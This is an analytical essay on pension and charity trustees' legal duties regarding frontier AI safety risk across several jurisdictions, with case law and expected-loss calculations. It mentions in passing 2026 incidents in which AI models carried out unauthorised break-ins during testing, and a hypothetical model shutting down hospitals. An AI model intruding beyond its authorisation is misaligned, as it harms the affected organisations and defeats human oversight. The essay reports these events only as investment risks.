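Charities have more freedom because their purposes are not financial. In *Harries v Church Commissioners* (1992), the Bishop of Oxford asked the court to declare that the Commissioners, who managed the Church of England's endowment, must not invest in ways incompatible with Christianity, even if avoiding such investments risked significant financial loss. The Commissioners already avoided armaments, gambling, alcohol and tobacco. The bishop's policy would have excluded more than a third of the British stock market by value. Sir Donald Nicholls refused the declaration but accepted the Commissioners' existing policy, which left them plenty of other investments. He said that a charity could avoid investments that directly conflicted with its work, as tobacco shares would for a cancer charity, or that would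 drive away its donors. It could also act on moral grounds if doing so carried no risk of significant financial loss.

In *Butler-Sloss v Charity Commission* (2022), two charities with environmental and anti-poverty aims asked the High Court to confirm that they could exclude investments inconsistent with the Paris climate agreement, even if their returns might suffer (Somers-Joce and Koch 2022). The court agreed. *Ethical Investment by Charity Trustees*, a note in the Cambridge Law Journal, describes the decision as significant because it gives charity trustees wider discretion than lawyers had previously recognised.

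The Charity Commission's *Update on investment guidance following Butler-Sloss case* reproduces the judge's summary of the law in full. Trustees who reasonably think an investment may conflict with the charity's purposes must weigh how likely and serious the conflict is against how likely and serious the financial effect of excluding the investment would be. If they do this properly and reach a proportionate policy, a court will not fault them, even if other trustees might have chosen differently. The judge also told trustees to be careful about decisions on purely moral grounds, because a charity's supporters may legitimately disagree. A charity that funds research into preventing AI accidents could therefore exclude a reckless developer quite easily, while a donkey sanctuary would have to show how AI relates to its purposes. A pension scheme can't use the same argument, because a dangerous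 AI model doesn't conflict with the purpose of paying pensions unless it threatens the scheme's money.

### Members who fear AI

In *Fiduciary Duties of Investment Intermediaries* (2014), the Law Commission, a public body that reviews the law of England and Wales, tried to settle which factors pension trustees may act on. It defined financial factors as any that are relevant to balancing returns against risks. Trustees may generally act on non-financial factors if they pass two tests, which the Financial Markets Law Committee's *Pension Fund Trustees and Fiduciary Duties* (2024) sets out. They must have "good reason to think that scheme members would share the concern", and the decision must not risk significant financial detriment to the fund.

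Three Supreme Court judges approved these tests in 2020, in the Palestine Solidarity Campaign's case about local government pensions. The dispute was about ministers' guidance to those schemes, not the tests themselves, so a later court might treat the approval as persuasive rather than binding. Most trustees could reasonably rely on the tests, although a committee of the Association of Pension Lawyers disagreed with the Law Commission's analysis in June 2020.

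Suppose the example fund were a British scheme and 70% of its members said in a survey that AI frightened them. The survey would not satisfy the first test, because fearing AI is different from wanting the fund to avoid it. A member who expects AI to take her job might want the fund to own the developer's shares as insurance. The board would have to ask whether members wanted it to exclude frontier developers and tell them what that might cost. Even a clear majority might not be enough. The Law Commission did not require unanimity, but it expected trustees to concentrate on financial factors if members were seriously divided. It thought trustees could more safely assume agreement about activities that treaties prohibit, such as making cluster bombs. No treaty bans frontier AI, and many members will use it at work.

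The second test depends on the size of the exclusion. If the board sold the whole $2 billion stake and the developer's shares then returned 12% in a year while the rest of the portfolio returned 8%, the fund would give up $80 million, or 0.08% of its assets. If the shares doubled instead, it would give up $1.84 billion, or 1.84%. No British court has said what percentage counts as significant. The board could defend the smaller loss, but because the test is about risk, it would also need advice on the larger one. Excluding every chipmaker and cloud company that depends on AI would be much harder to justify.

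Trustees have an easier option where members choose their own funds. They can offer a fund that excludes frontier AI developers alongside the default, so only the members who want it bear the cost.

None of this applies if the board's reason is financial. The Financial Markets Law Committee stresses that whether a factor is financial depends on the motive for considering it, not its subject. A board that fears lawsuits against the developer doesn't need to survey anybody. It also has less freedom to ignore the matter, because trustees must take financially material factors into account, as A&O Shearman notes. Investment regulations require schemes to state their policy on such factors, including any environmental, social and governance considerations that the trustees judge financially material. A board could not avoid its duty to consider material factors by failing to ask whether a factor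 is material, since prudence requires a reasonable inquiry.

### Risks that nobody can put a number on

AI safety risk is difficult to measure, so a cautious trustee might conclude that they can't take it into account. The Financial Markets Law Committee, which looks for legal uncertainty in financial markets, addressed the same concern about climate change in a 2024 paper. The paper is neither law nor formal advice, but trustees' lawyers cite it widely.

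The paper starts from the Law Commission's definition of a financial factor, which does not require the factor to be quantified. In a section called "Numbers and narrative", the paper accepts reasoned description as evidence alongside figures. Trustees should usually consider the whole fund and the economic and financial systems around it. They must also find out what their advisers' work leaves out, and consider any relevant omissions themselves. If a consultant's climate model leaves out the collapse of an ice sheet, for example, the trustees should not treat the risk of collapse as zero. Courts do not expect trustees to have perfect foresight, and too much caution is as inconsistent with their duties as too little.

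Most of this reasoning applies equally to AI. The committee considers its approach relevant to other sustainability issues, and no step in the argument is specific to climate. A trustee can therefore weigh the chance of a serious AI incident based on a well-argued description of how it would happen and what it would cost.

The evidence is much thinner for AI safety than for climate change. Trustees considering climate change have established physical science, published scenarios and emissions data for most large companies. The regulations name climate change, and large schemes have had to report on it since the rules began to take effect in October 2021. AI safety has no settled scenarios, and experts disagree widely about the worst outcomes. The argument that trustees may weigh the risk therefore applies more readily to AI than the argument that they must, because it is harder to show that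 every competent trustee would regard AI risk as material. Timing makes the case easier for AI. A scheme whose members are nearly all retired may doubt that the worst climate damage will arrive in time to affect them, whereas the break-ins of July 2026 disrupted OpenAI's training plans within weeks.

The Pensions Regulator, which supervises British workplace schemes, published guidance on AI in October 2026 that covers concentration rather than safety. The regulator expects trustees to add up their direct and indirect exposure to AI and to test the portfolio against severe but plausible market conditions, according to Actuarial Post's *TPR guidance on “hidden” AI risks in pension portfolios*. A&O Shearman's *UK Pensions* (2026) adds that trustees should review how index funds become more concentrated as AI companies grow. The regulator's scenarios include tighter regulation, disappointing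 adoption and overinvestment, and it does not tell schemes to sell, as Arab48's *بريطانيا تطالب بفحص محافظ التقاعد الاستثمارية* (2026) reports. A serious safety incident could lead to tighter regulation, so a board could include one in the stress test the regulator already expects it to run.

### The promised guidance on trustees' duties

Campaigners for a broader view of fiduciary duty hoped Parliament would change the law. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, proposed that the Pension Schemes Bill let trustees consider system-wide risks, members' views and the foreseeable effects of their investments. In December 2025 the pensions minister, Torsten Bell, promised statutory guidance instead, according to the pensions magazine IPE. An amendment before the House of Lords in March 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Pension Schemes Bill* (2026), would have required trustees to have regard to such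 guidance and given ministers six months to issue it. The Lords defeated the government's attempt to include this in the Act, the law firm CMS reports. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026 without it.

The Department for Work and Pensions went ahead with non-statutory guidance and opened a consultation on a draft on 5 November 2026. Conway's *Govt launches trustee fiduciary duty guidance consultation* reports that the draft lists technological developments among the factors that may be financially material. The draft encourages trustees to consider long-term and systemic risks that are uncertain or hard to quantify, and to work with other investors on risks that one scheme can't manage alone. Trustees may also consider how their investments could affect members' future living costs, if there is a credible financial connection. That connection would be hard to show for AI. A cyberattack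 by an AI system might raise electricity prices, but a board would have to explain how selling its own shares made the attack less likely.

Bell told the House of Commons on 23 November that the draft creates no new "legal duties, protections or liabilities", according to UK Parliament's *Pension Funds* (2026). A trustee who followed the draft and was sued could cite it as a respectable authority but would have no immunity. The final version is due in early 2027.

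Sir Robin Knowles, the High Court judge who chaired the group that drafted the guidance, expects courts to respect it because it has come "from the sector as a whole", according to Solicitors Journal's *New guidance aims to clarify fiduciary duties*. He is probably right, but the agreement is less independent than it looks. Knowles also chaired the working group behind the 2024 paper. O'Brien and Lewis, who cite that paper to support their account of trustees' duties, both sat on the working group.

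Before Parliament passed the Act, O'Brien and Lewis had called for a change in the regulations. They argued that each board may think itself too small to affect a systemic risk, so none acts. Their draft would have made it legally safe, but not compulsory, to consider how a scheme's investments affect the economy and members' standard of living. *How fiduciary duty is shaping pension fund attitudes towards climate risk*, an opinion article reposted by Pension Policy International, doubts that new wording would help. It points out that in 2006 Parliament told company directors to consider other stakeholders, and lawyers still argue about how much weight to give them.

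Under one reserve power in the Act, ministers may require some schemes to hold certain "qualifying assets". Using this power would override trustees' ordinary investment duties, according to Mondaq's *Mandation and pension scheme investment*. It is due to lapse by 2032 if ministers haven't used it.

### The European Union

The EU's 2016 directive on occupational pension funds, known as IORP II, requires member states to impose a "prudent person" rule. Funds must invest in the best long-term interests of members and beneficiaries as a whole, and ensure the security, quality, liquidity and profitability of the portfolio. They must also avoid relying too heavily on any one company.

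Article 19 of the directive requires member states to let funds consider the potential long-term impact of their investment decisions on environmental, social and governance factors, a permission that British pension law lacks. This covers an investment's effects on the world as well as risks to the investment itself. A Dutch or Irish fund could therefore consider the harm that a developer might do to the public, as long as the decision still served members' best long-term interests. The directive does not mention AI safety, but the shutdown of a hospital by an out-of-control AI model would fairly clearly count as a social factor.

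The directive requires a fund's risk management to cover environmental, social and governance (ESG) risks to its portfolio. Each fund must also assess its own risks at least every three years. If it considers ESG factors in its investment decisions, that assessment must cover new or emerging risks, including loss of value from regulatory change. A government order to withdraw a frontier model would be one such change.

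In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to revise the directive, mainly to help funds grow and invest more easily in shares and private companies. The proposal would keep the prudent-person rule. It could also lead funds to invest more in unlisted AI developers, which disclose less about their safety practices than listed ones. The 2016 rules apply until the EU adopts a revision and member states write it into national law.

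### Canada and Australia

Canada's federal Pension Benefits Standards Act, which covers plans in industries such as banking and railways, requires administrators to invest as a reasonable and prudent person would invest a pension fund's portfolio. Provinces regulate most other workplace plans. Ontario makes plans disclose whether and how they use environmental, social and governance factors. In Manitoba, an administrator who uses a non-financial criterion does not breach the trust if the investment is otherwise prudent and the plan's terms don't forbid it, so the ethical version of the test trade is safer there than in Ontario. CPP Investments, which manages the national pension fund, has its own statute and must seek the maximum return without undue risk of loss. Young Canadians are suing it over climate risk.

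Australia has the strictest wording of the four jurisdictions. Since July 2021, trustees of superannuation (pension) funds have had to act in members' "best financial interests". Parliament added the word "financial" to the existing duty. If the regulator seeks a penalty for breach, the trustee must produce evidence that it met the duty. A board that underweighted an AI developer would therefore want its financial analysis on file before it traded. *McVeigh v REST*, a member's suit over climate risk, was settled without a ruling on how the duty applies to such risks.

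An annual performance test also makes Australian trustees wary of departing from an index. A default fund fails if its return falls more than half a percentage point a year short of its benchmark over roughly a decade. After two failures in a row, it can't accept new members. For the example fund, holding 1% in the developer instead of 2% would lower its return by half a point in a year only if the developer's shares beat the rest of the portfolio by 50 percentage points. They would have to do so year after year for the fund to fail for that reason alone. The test is a poor reason to reject a modest underweight, although it could matter to a fund already close to the limit.

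### The Freshfields reports and their critics

The law firm Freshfields has twice compared investors' duties across countries, both times for organisations that promote responsible investment. Its 2005 report for the UN Environment Programme's Finance Initiative covered nine jurisdictions and concluded that using environmental, social and governance factors to predict financial performance more reliably was "clearly permissible and is arguably required in all jurisdictions". Under its reading, investors had to consider these factors if they were financially relevant or if beneficiaries had reached a consensus about them, and could also use them to choose between investments of equal financial value. American regulators now propose to stop company pension plans from using the factors to break such ties.

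*A Legal Framework for Impact* (2021) examined whether investors in eleven jurisdictions may try to reduce a social or environmental problem, as well as protect themselves from it. The answer depends on their reason. Suppose the example fund presses the developer to accept independent testing because an accident would hurt the fund's returns. Freshfields calls this an instrumental aim, and found that investors generally must consider pursuing such aims if doing so is likely to work. If the fund pressed for testing to protect strangers, their protection would be an end in itself, which most legal systems give investors much less room to pursue.

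The philosopher Joakim Sandberg argued in *Socially Responsible Investment and Fiduciary Duty* (2011) that enthusiasm for the first report was premature. The report's strongest arguments rest on financial relevance, so they don't help an investor who would lose money by acting on a concern for society. The American trust scholars Schanzenbach and Sitkoff reject the claim that prudence requires this style of investing. A trustee might study the same factors and reasonably decide that market prices already reflect them correctly, or even overstate their importance.

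Both objections are sound, but neither refutes the narrower claim that a fiduciary must look into a risk that appears financially material. The trustee must then use judgment to decide what to do. The 2021 report's duty to consider pursuing a goal is weaker for AI than it first appears, because it depends on the investor's influence. If the developer were worth $1.75 trillion, as Anthropic was after its first day of trading, the example fund's $2 billion would buy about 0.11% of it. That is too small a stake to change the company's conduct without help from other shareholders.

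### The four jurisdictions compared

| Jurisdiction | May weigh AI safety risk | Must weigh it | Must not | Main authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | As a financial factor, or as members' ethical concern if it passes both Law Commission tests | If it is financially material to the scheme | Follow the trustees' own moral or political views, or risk significant loss for an ethical aim | *Cowan v Scargill*; Law Commission (2014); Investment Regulations 2005 |
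| European Union | As a financial factor, and for its long-term effect on society | If it is a material risk to the portfolio | Put another aim ahead of members' best long-term interests | IORP II directive and national law |
| Canada | As a financial factor; Manitoba also allows non-financial criteria | If a reasonable and prudent investor would | Make an imprudent investment for the sake of a cause | Pension Benefits Standards Act; provincial statutes |
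| Australia | As a financial factor | If a prudent superannuation trustee would | Act against members' best financial interests | Superannuation Industry (Supervision) Act 1993 |

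## Deciding whether AI safety risk is a financial factor

All of these legal systems let a fiduciary weigh a financial factor, and most expect one to look into a factor that may be material. The argument that AI safety risk qualifies, and that trustees must therefore ask about it, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI safety risk is foreseeable.
2. It could materially affect the value of an investment.
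3. A prudent investor investigates foreseeable risks that could be material.
4. So a fiduciary who holds an exposed investment and never asks about the risk may be in breach of duty.

Calvello's column for Institutional Investor, published on 3 August 2026, is the fullest recent statement of this argument. A consultant and police pension trustee who also chairs the climate advisory panel of Maryland's state retirement system, Calvello writes as a practitioner and cites no cases. He argues that fiduciary duty has never required certainty about a risk, "only that the risk be foreseeable and material", and he thinks frontier AI safety risk is now both.

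*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that a trustee who ignored a risk others had publicly identified could not later claim that nobody knew about it. In *The Pope has moral power but won't set the global agenda*, Friedman writes that an institution that refuses to measure its exposure to technologies such as AI is "avoiding its job".

Academic lawyers have written more about whether trustees may use AI to pick investments than about whether they must account for AI safety risk. Palkowski, in *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine*, asks whether American trust law allows trustees to delegate to algorithms, and Brown, in *Artificial intelligence & Trusts and Trustees*, examines AI investment tools. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) is more useful here. It covers the liability of developers rather than investors, but its legal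 material is relevant to the second and third premises.

### Is the risk foreseeable?

Another unauthorised intrusion by an AI model is foreseeable because AI models already carried out break-ins in 2026. There is no such precedent for a much larger disaster, which is foreseeable only because qualified people expect one. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers said AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety-testing team at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. They also report a warning by a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly that stopping the OpenAI incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems.

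The first premise is therefore sound, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest, because a public warning can show that a risk is foreseeable without showing that it is big enough to matter. Anthropic's prospectus contains 93 pages of risk factors, and no trustee can investigate everything that a company's lawyers list.

### Could it change what an investment is worth?

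Suppose the example fund's board estimates a 2% annual chance of an incident that halves the developer's share price. The expected loss on its $2 billion stake is $20 million a year, which is 1% of the stake but only 0.02% of the fund. A $200,000 inquiry would pay for itself if it had a one in 100 chance of helping the board avoid that loss. For a fund with $7 million in the developer, as New York City's funds had before the listing, the expected loss would be $70,000 a year, which would justify little more than an email to the manager.

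Disagreement over forecasts of AI disaster weakens the case for a duty to act on the risk much more than the case for a duty to consider it. If one expert puts the annual chance of such an incident at 0.1% and another at 10%, the example fund's expected annual loss is anywhere from $1 million to $100 million. The board can't decide whether to sell based on a range that wide, but even the lowest figure would justify asking some questions.

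Limited liability also restricts what counts as material. Shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so if an accident bankrupts the developer, the fund loses the same $2 billion on its shares whether the damage to the public is $2 trillion or $10 trillion. Kierans and colleagues describe how the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits American nuclear operators' exposure further, by capping their liability for radiological damage at the maximum insurance available to the industry. A similar cap for AI developers would reduce shareholders' losses from a severe accident and leave victims or taxpayers to bear the remaining damage. Kierans and colleagues also want developers to be liable for misuse by others, as nuclear operators are when poor security lets a third party cause harm. If courts agreed, a developer could have to pay for harm that criminals caused with a model stolen from it.

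### Developers and the companies that use their models

A bank that uses a purchased model to approve loans has different risks from the company that built the model. SHARE's *Investor Briefing on Responsible AI* (2026), from a Canadian group that advises investors, concentrates on companies like the bank. It cites facial recognition that misidentifies Black people, surveillance with few safeguards, and the replacement of workers. These can be financial factors too, but a bank can usually correct the fault, change supplier or go back to human loan officers. A frontier developer that loses control of its model can't switch to another company's model without giving up its business.

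The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction, as Kierans and colleagues explain. It classes a system as "high-risk" mainly by its use, for example in recruitment or policing, but classes a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" by its capabilities. It presumes that a model has those capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The most capable models can be dangerous during training, before any customer has used them.

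Calvello doesn't distinguish companies that develop AI models from companies that use them when he argues that if a breach can happen at OpenAI, it could just as easily happen at a smaller company in a private equity portfolio. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its own models, including an unreleased one, with reduced safeguards. A software firm that builds a finished model into its accounting product doesn't normally run such tests. The firm could still suffer if the model misbehaved in use, so a trustee has reason to ask who can override the system and what the supplier's contract covers.

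Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking both kinds of company the same questions, because an automated error can repeat a million times before anyone notices. They say a whole portfolio has no hedge against this. That claim seems too strong, since companies use different models for different jobs, and a bank may gain from a rival's faulty credit decisions. A flaw in a model that thousands of companies share would be harder to diversify away.

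### What a prudent investor would look into

Calvello's own evidence is a problem for the third premise. He says almost no asset owners ask about frontier AI safety. If prudence means doing what competent investors do, and they don't ask, then not asking looks prudent.

Common practice is weak protection for an investor if everyone has overlooked the same risk. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American negligence case in which a court found a tugboat owner at fault for not carrying a working radio receiver, although most tugs did not have one either. A radio cost little compared with the cargo the tug lost. By the same reasoning, an investor could be careless for not asking a few inexpensive questions about a $2 billion stake, even if no other fund asked them. The case is not trust law, however, and ERISA does compare a fiduciary with others who are familiar with such matters.

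Another objection is that asking would have been useless. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, so they could not have explained it to a shareholder in June. Calvello's questions partly avoid this problem because they concern controls rather than incidents. He would ask whether an outsider can verify the controls, how quickly the fund would learn of a failure, and whether anyone has the authority to halt deployment and has ever used it. A developer can answer those questions before anything goes wrong, though its answers may be worthless if no outsider can check them.

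Trustees also have wide discretion over investments, and an article on LexBlog notes that the modern prudent investor rule gives them latitude that earlier trustees lacked. Two boards could read the same analysis of the developer, and one could keep its 2% while the other cut to 1%, without either being imprudent. This discretion is a good argument against the claim that trustees must sell, but a weak defense for a board that never examined the risk, because such a board has not exercised any judgment. Boards have some choice about how closely to look, and a fund with thousands of holdings can reasonably leave most of the work to its managers.

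### Relying on the market price

For listed shares, the best legal reply to Calvello comes from *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer*. Fifth Third, an American bank, offered employees a retirement plan with several funds, one of which held almost only the bank's own shares. The bank paid its matching contributions into that fund first, although employees could then move them. Martin, Renaud and colleagues (2014), in *Supreme Court Adopts New Prudence Pleading Requirements for ERISA Stock-Drop Cases*, recount that two members sued in 2008, arguing that the shares had become too risky for the plan once the bank moved from conservative lending into subprime loans. The share price fell by 74%, according to Justia's summary of the appeal, *Dudenhoefer v. Fifth Third Bancorp* (2012).

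The trial judge dismissed the case. Courts at the time presumed that holding an employer's shares was prudent, and the judge required the members to show that the fiduciaries knew of an imminent threat to the bank's survival. An appeals court revived the case. In June 2014 the Supreme Court unanimously abolished the presumption and sent the case back, but it gave fiduciaries a different protection. Absent special circumstances, claims that a fiduciary should have seen from public information alone that the market had mispriced a publicly traded share are "implausible as a general rule", according to the judgment quoted in SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis*. A fiduciary may usually treat the price on a major stock market as the best available estimate of a share's value. The Court drew on its decision two days earlier in *Halliburton Co. v. Erica P. John Fund, Inc.* (2014), which concerned the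 presumption that prices in an efficient market reflect all material public information.

The Court also rejected Fifth Third's argument that the duty of prudence should be milder for its pension plan because the plan was partly meant to promote employee ownership. It reasoned that the financial benefits fiduciaries must pursue do not include whatever employees gain from owning part of their employer.

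The ruling on prices is a problem for Calvello, who calls frontier AI risk "unpriced" without offering evidence from prices. If a plan member sued because trustees had kept a listed developer's shares after widely reported break-ins, the claim would be the kind the Court considers implausible. The Court did not say what would count as special circumstances. Hodgson Russ' *BP, RadioShack, IBM, and Whole Foods Beat Stock Drop Lawsuits* (2016) shows how hard such suits are to win. Of these cases, BP's is the closest parallel to an AI accident because it followed the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig explosion.

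An inquiry can achieve less if the board trusts the market price. If other investors already expect the 2% chance of a halving and have marked the shares down for it, the example fund would save nothing by selling. But even if the price is fair, the board must still decide how much of the company to own and how to vote its shares, and an ordinary pension plan, unlike the fund in the Fifth Third case, has a duty to diversify. The Fifth Third ruling interprets ERISA, so a British trustee could cite it only as persuasive foreign authority.

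The Court held that the duty of prudence cannot require a fiduciary to break securities law, which prohibits trading on inside information. If the developer told the board in confidence about an undisclosed break-in, the board could not lawfully sell because of it.

### Private stakes

Fiduciaries have much less protection when they hold shares with no public market. Holland & Knight's *A New Reality for ESOP Fiduciaries* (2014) called the Fifth Third ruling "not particularly helpful" to those who hold a private employer's shares, because they lost the old presumption that they had acted prudently and had no market price to rely on instead.

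Justia's *Perez v. Vinoskey et al* shows that a court may examine whether an employee plan paid too much for shares in a private company. The Labor Department sued over a plan's 2010 purchase of 51,000 shares in Sentry Equipment Erectors from the company's chief executive. The plan paid $406 a share, or about $20.7 million in total, which the Department alleged was more than fair market value. ERISA has special rules for purchases from insiders, so the case does not apply directly to a pension fund that buys into a venture capital fund. But both kinds of investment require someone to estimate what the shares are worth, and a careful estimate of an AI developer's value would include the cost of a serious safety failure.

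The price from a private funding round is less reliable than a stock market price. A few buyers negotiate it, often getting rights that other shareholders lack, and it may be months old. Calvello adds that investors in private developers generally can't vote or press for changes as public shareholders can. The argument for a duty to ask is therefore strongest for private stakes. These included Anthropic's shares when he wrote in August 2026, but since the company listed in November, its shareholders have had a market price to rely on. Investors in OpenAI, which ruled out a listing in 2026, have not.

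### Safety language and other aims

Critics of ESG suspect that campaigners describe political goals as financial risks. An earlier article by Calvello, published in Institutional Investor on 29 June 2026, lends some support to that suspicion. In it, he asks whether union pension funds should put new money into private funds that back AI designed to replace workers. Calvello says that this is not an ESG question and that he does not want pension funds to sacrifice risk-adjusted returns. His financial argument is that if AI displaces union members, fewer workers will pay into the pension funds.

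That is a financial factor, but it doesn't support his conclusion. If AI is going to displace the members anyway, shares in the companies that profit from it would partly make up for the lost contributions. Refusing to buy them would leave the fund more exposed to that loss, unless the refusal slowed the displacement. The rest of the article is about inequality, democracy and the values of the labour movement, and his conclusion seems to depend on those.

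The August column is more disciplined, because it asks trustees to investigate without telling them what to decide. Rosenbacke and colleagues are more open about having another aim. They call fiduciary exposure an "instrument with teeth" for getting AI laboratories to answer questions about control, and remind investors that they can withhold money. Friedman wants large asset owners to do what governments and religion cannot, by making capital conditional on AI oversight. Trustees who adopted either aim would have the mixed-motive problem that Schanzenbach and Sitkoff describe.

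A board can test its reasoning by imagining the same expected loss from a cause it has no feelings about, such as contamination at a drug factory. If it would not spend the same effort or make the same trade in that case, it should suspect that something other than members' financial interests is driving its decision on AI safety risk.

### If nobody survives

Warnings about AI often concern human extinction, and Calvello includes "existential harm" in his definition of AI safety. But extinction gives a pension fund no financial reason to prefer one investment to another. If no beneficiary survives, government bonds, farmland and gold are as worthless as shares in an AI developer.

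Let *x* be the probability of extinction, and let *A* and *B* be the expected payoffs of two investments if people survive. If the payoff in extinction is counted as zero, the investments are worth (1 − *x*)*A* and (1 − *x*)*B*. So the investment with the higher expected payoff if people survive is better for any *x* below 1. The table applies this to a dollar invested for ten years, using made-up probabilities and payoffs.

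| Outcome | Chance | $1 in the developer | $1 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster | 85% | $2.20 | $2.00 |
| Survivable disaster | 5% | $0.40 | $1.80 |
| Extinction | 10% | $0 | $0 |
| Expected payoff | | $1.89 | $1.79 |

The developer is the better investment on these figures. A trustee who assumed that a dollar invested elsewhere would still grow to $2.00 even after extinction would value that dollar at $1.99 and wrongly reject the developer. The choice depends on the chance of a survivable disaster. If that chance rose above 11.25%, with extinction still at 10%, the other investments would be better.

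Two small qualifications apply. First, a steady risk of extinction makes distant payments less valuable, because people may not be alive to receive them. A 10% chance over a decade is equivalent to an extra discount rate of about 1.05% a year. This could favour investments that pay out sooner, but it would apply to a young forest as much as to an AI company. Second, investors might sell AI shares in a panic before extinction, but even if a fund sold in time, its beneficiaries would have little time to use the proceeds.

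The financial case for considering AI safety therefore cannot rest directly on the most alarming estimates. Hubinger's estimate does not bear directly on whether to own the developer, although someone who believes it may also expect smaller disasters to be more frequent, and those still matter financially. A model might shut down hospitals and expose its developer to years of lawsuits, or a government might order the developer to withdraw its main product. In either case, the beneficiaries would still be alive, other companies would still be paying dividends, and the fund would have lost money it could have kept.

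### Could "best interests" mean more than money?

It seems odd that a trustee must consider a lawsuit against the developer but need not consider the members' deaths. Staying alive is surely in the members' interests, and nearly all of them share that interest, unlike a moral objection to alcohol.

Under ERISA, the Fifth Third ruling prevents trustees from counting members' survival as a benefit, because it is not a financial one. The statute governing Australian trustees also uses the word "financial". British law leaves a little more room, since Megarry said only that best interests are "normally" financial, and O'Brien and Lewis describe continuing uncertainty about how trustees should treat beneficiaries' wellbeing. But Megarry rejected benefits that were too remote, and a trustee would have to show that the fund's own decision made its members safer.

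Even a generous reading of "best interests" would do little to justify divestment. Suppose, very optimistically, that the example fund cuts the chance of extinction by one in a billion by moving $1 billion out of the developer. If the fund has 500,000 members and values each life at $10 million, the gain to them is worth $5,000. On the assumptions used earlier for American plans, the same trade costs members an expected $28 million a year if the board puts the annual chance of a serious incident at 2%. Counting all eight billion people alive would raise the gain to $80 million and make the trade worthwhile, but almost all of that gain would go to people to whom the trustees owe no duty.

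Rose's *Public Wealth Maximization* would let American public funds count more of those people. Under its proposal, funds would give particular attention to harms that cost much more to repair than to prevent. Extinction is the extreme case because nobody would be left to repair it. But in a state with 20 million residents, their combined gain would still be only $200,000.

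## Counting harm to the rest of the portfolio

Trustees can count harm to the other companies the fund owns as a reason to act, though they generally can't count harm to strangers. Those other companies make up $98 billion of the example fund's $100 billion. Suppose the developer saves money by skipping a security test, and one of its models then disables card payments across the country for a week. The developer's shareholders keep the saving, while shops and banks bear most of the damage. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality. An investor that owns shares in all of these companies may lose more from the accident than it gained from the saving.

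### Owners of the whole market

Writers on corporate governance began calling such investors "universal owners" in the 1990s. Robert Monks and Nell Minow argued in 1996 that a pension fund could care about reducing pollution or training workers, which the owner of a single company would see as an expense that put it behind its rivals. In 2011 a report for the UN-backed Principles for Responsible Investment concluded that reducing environmental damage was in these owners' financial interest.

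In *Systematic Stewardship*, the Columbia law professor Jeffrey Gordon (2022) connects this idea to portfolio theory. Diversification removes the risks peculiar to one company, but not systematic risk, which affects returns across the whole portfolio. A diversified fund also gains little if Burger King improves its restaurants, because the new customers mostly come from McDonald's, which the fund also owns. Gordon therefore wants index funds to concentrate on systematic risks, and proposes climate change, financial instability and, more tentatively, social instability. For example, a fund might oppose activist investors who want a large bank to take bigger risks, because the bank's collapse could reduce the value of everything else the fund owns.

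Gordon does not include AI among his three candidates, but a frontier developer resembles the bank more than the oil company. He concedes that no single company's emissions could set off a climate shock, whereas the failure of Lehman Brothers spread losses through the economy. A single developer's model might do so too. Gordon's argument also shows that selling does little to protect a fund. If the example fund sold its whole $2 billion stake, an accident could still damage the other $98 billion.

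Madison Condon's *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2019) argues that diversified shareholders may sometimes steer a company away from maximising its own profit. Its main example is ExxonMobil, whose products account for roughly 1% of global carbon dioxide emissions. Using an economic model that links emissions to world output, Condon calculates that a diversified investor would gain from a drastic cut in Exxon's production even if Exxon's shares fell sharply. The law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock object that other producers, including state oil companies, might simply pump more. Similarly, if an AI developer holds back a model for testing and its customers move to a less careful rival, an accident may be no less likely.

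### When a safety measure is worth its cost

Suppose a safety measure would cost the developer a share *c* of its value. The developer makes up a share *w* of the fund, and an accident would cut the value of everything else in the fund by *L*. The measure costs the fund *cw*. If it lowers the probability of an accident by Δ*p*, it saves the fund an expected Δ*p* × *L*(1 − *w*). The fund gains if

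Δ*p* > *cw* / (*L*(1 − *w*)).

For the example fund, let *c* be 5% and *L* be 10%. The measure costs the fund $100 million, and an accident would cost it $9.8 billion, so to break even the measure has to lower the probability of an accident by about 1.02 percentage points, for example from 3% to just under 2%. That probability covers the whole period in which the measure works, so if the period is ten years, the required reduction is only about a tenth of a point a year.

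| Input changed, with the others as above | Reduction needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 1.02 |
| Measure costs the developer 1% of its value | 0.20 |
| Measure costs the developer 20% | 4.08 |
| Developer is 0.1% of the fund | 0.05 |
| Developer is 10% of the fund | 5.56 |
| Accident cuts the rest of the fund by 1% | 10.2 |
| Accident cuts the rest of the fund by 30% | 0.34 |

The board can look up *w* and ask the developer about *c*, but it mostly has to guess *L*. If an accident reduced the value of the rest of the fund by only 0.1%, the required reduction would be 102 points, which is impossible. The break-ins of 2026 probably cost the wider market much less than 0.1%, so the formula justifies an expensive measure only if the board has reason to expect a far worse accident. That accident must also fall short of extinction, which would leave no portfolio to protect. Climate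 investors have more evidence to use. Paul Rissman, in *When Fiduciaries Collide*, cites an estimate by Norway's sovereign wealth fund that, under current policies, physical climate risk reduces the present value of its American shares by an average of 19%. He calls AI a rapidly growing concern for pension fiduciaries but gives no figure for it.

The formula also leaves out the measure's effect on other companies. Suppose a delay means businesses get useful software later and chipmakers sell less, lowering the value of the fund's other $98 billion by 0.1%. The fund loses another $98 million, and the required reduction roughly doubles, to 2.02 points. Because so much of the stock market now depends on AI, a board that counts the harm an accident would do to its other holdings must also count the harm of slowing AI down. But if the developer's lost customers go to Google, a fund that owns Google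 recovers some of its loss. And a board that dislikes large losses might reasonably accept a somewhat smaller reduction than the formula requires.

### Why a founder reaches another answer

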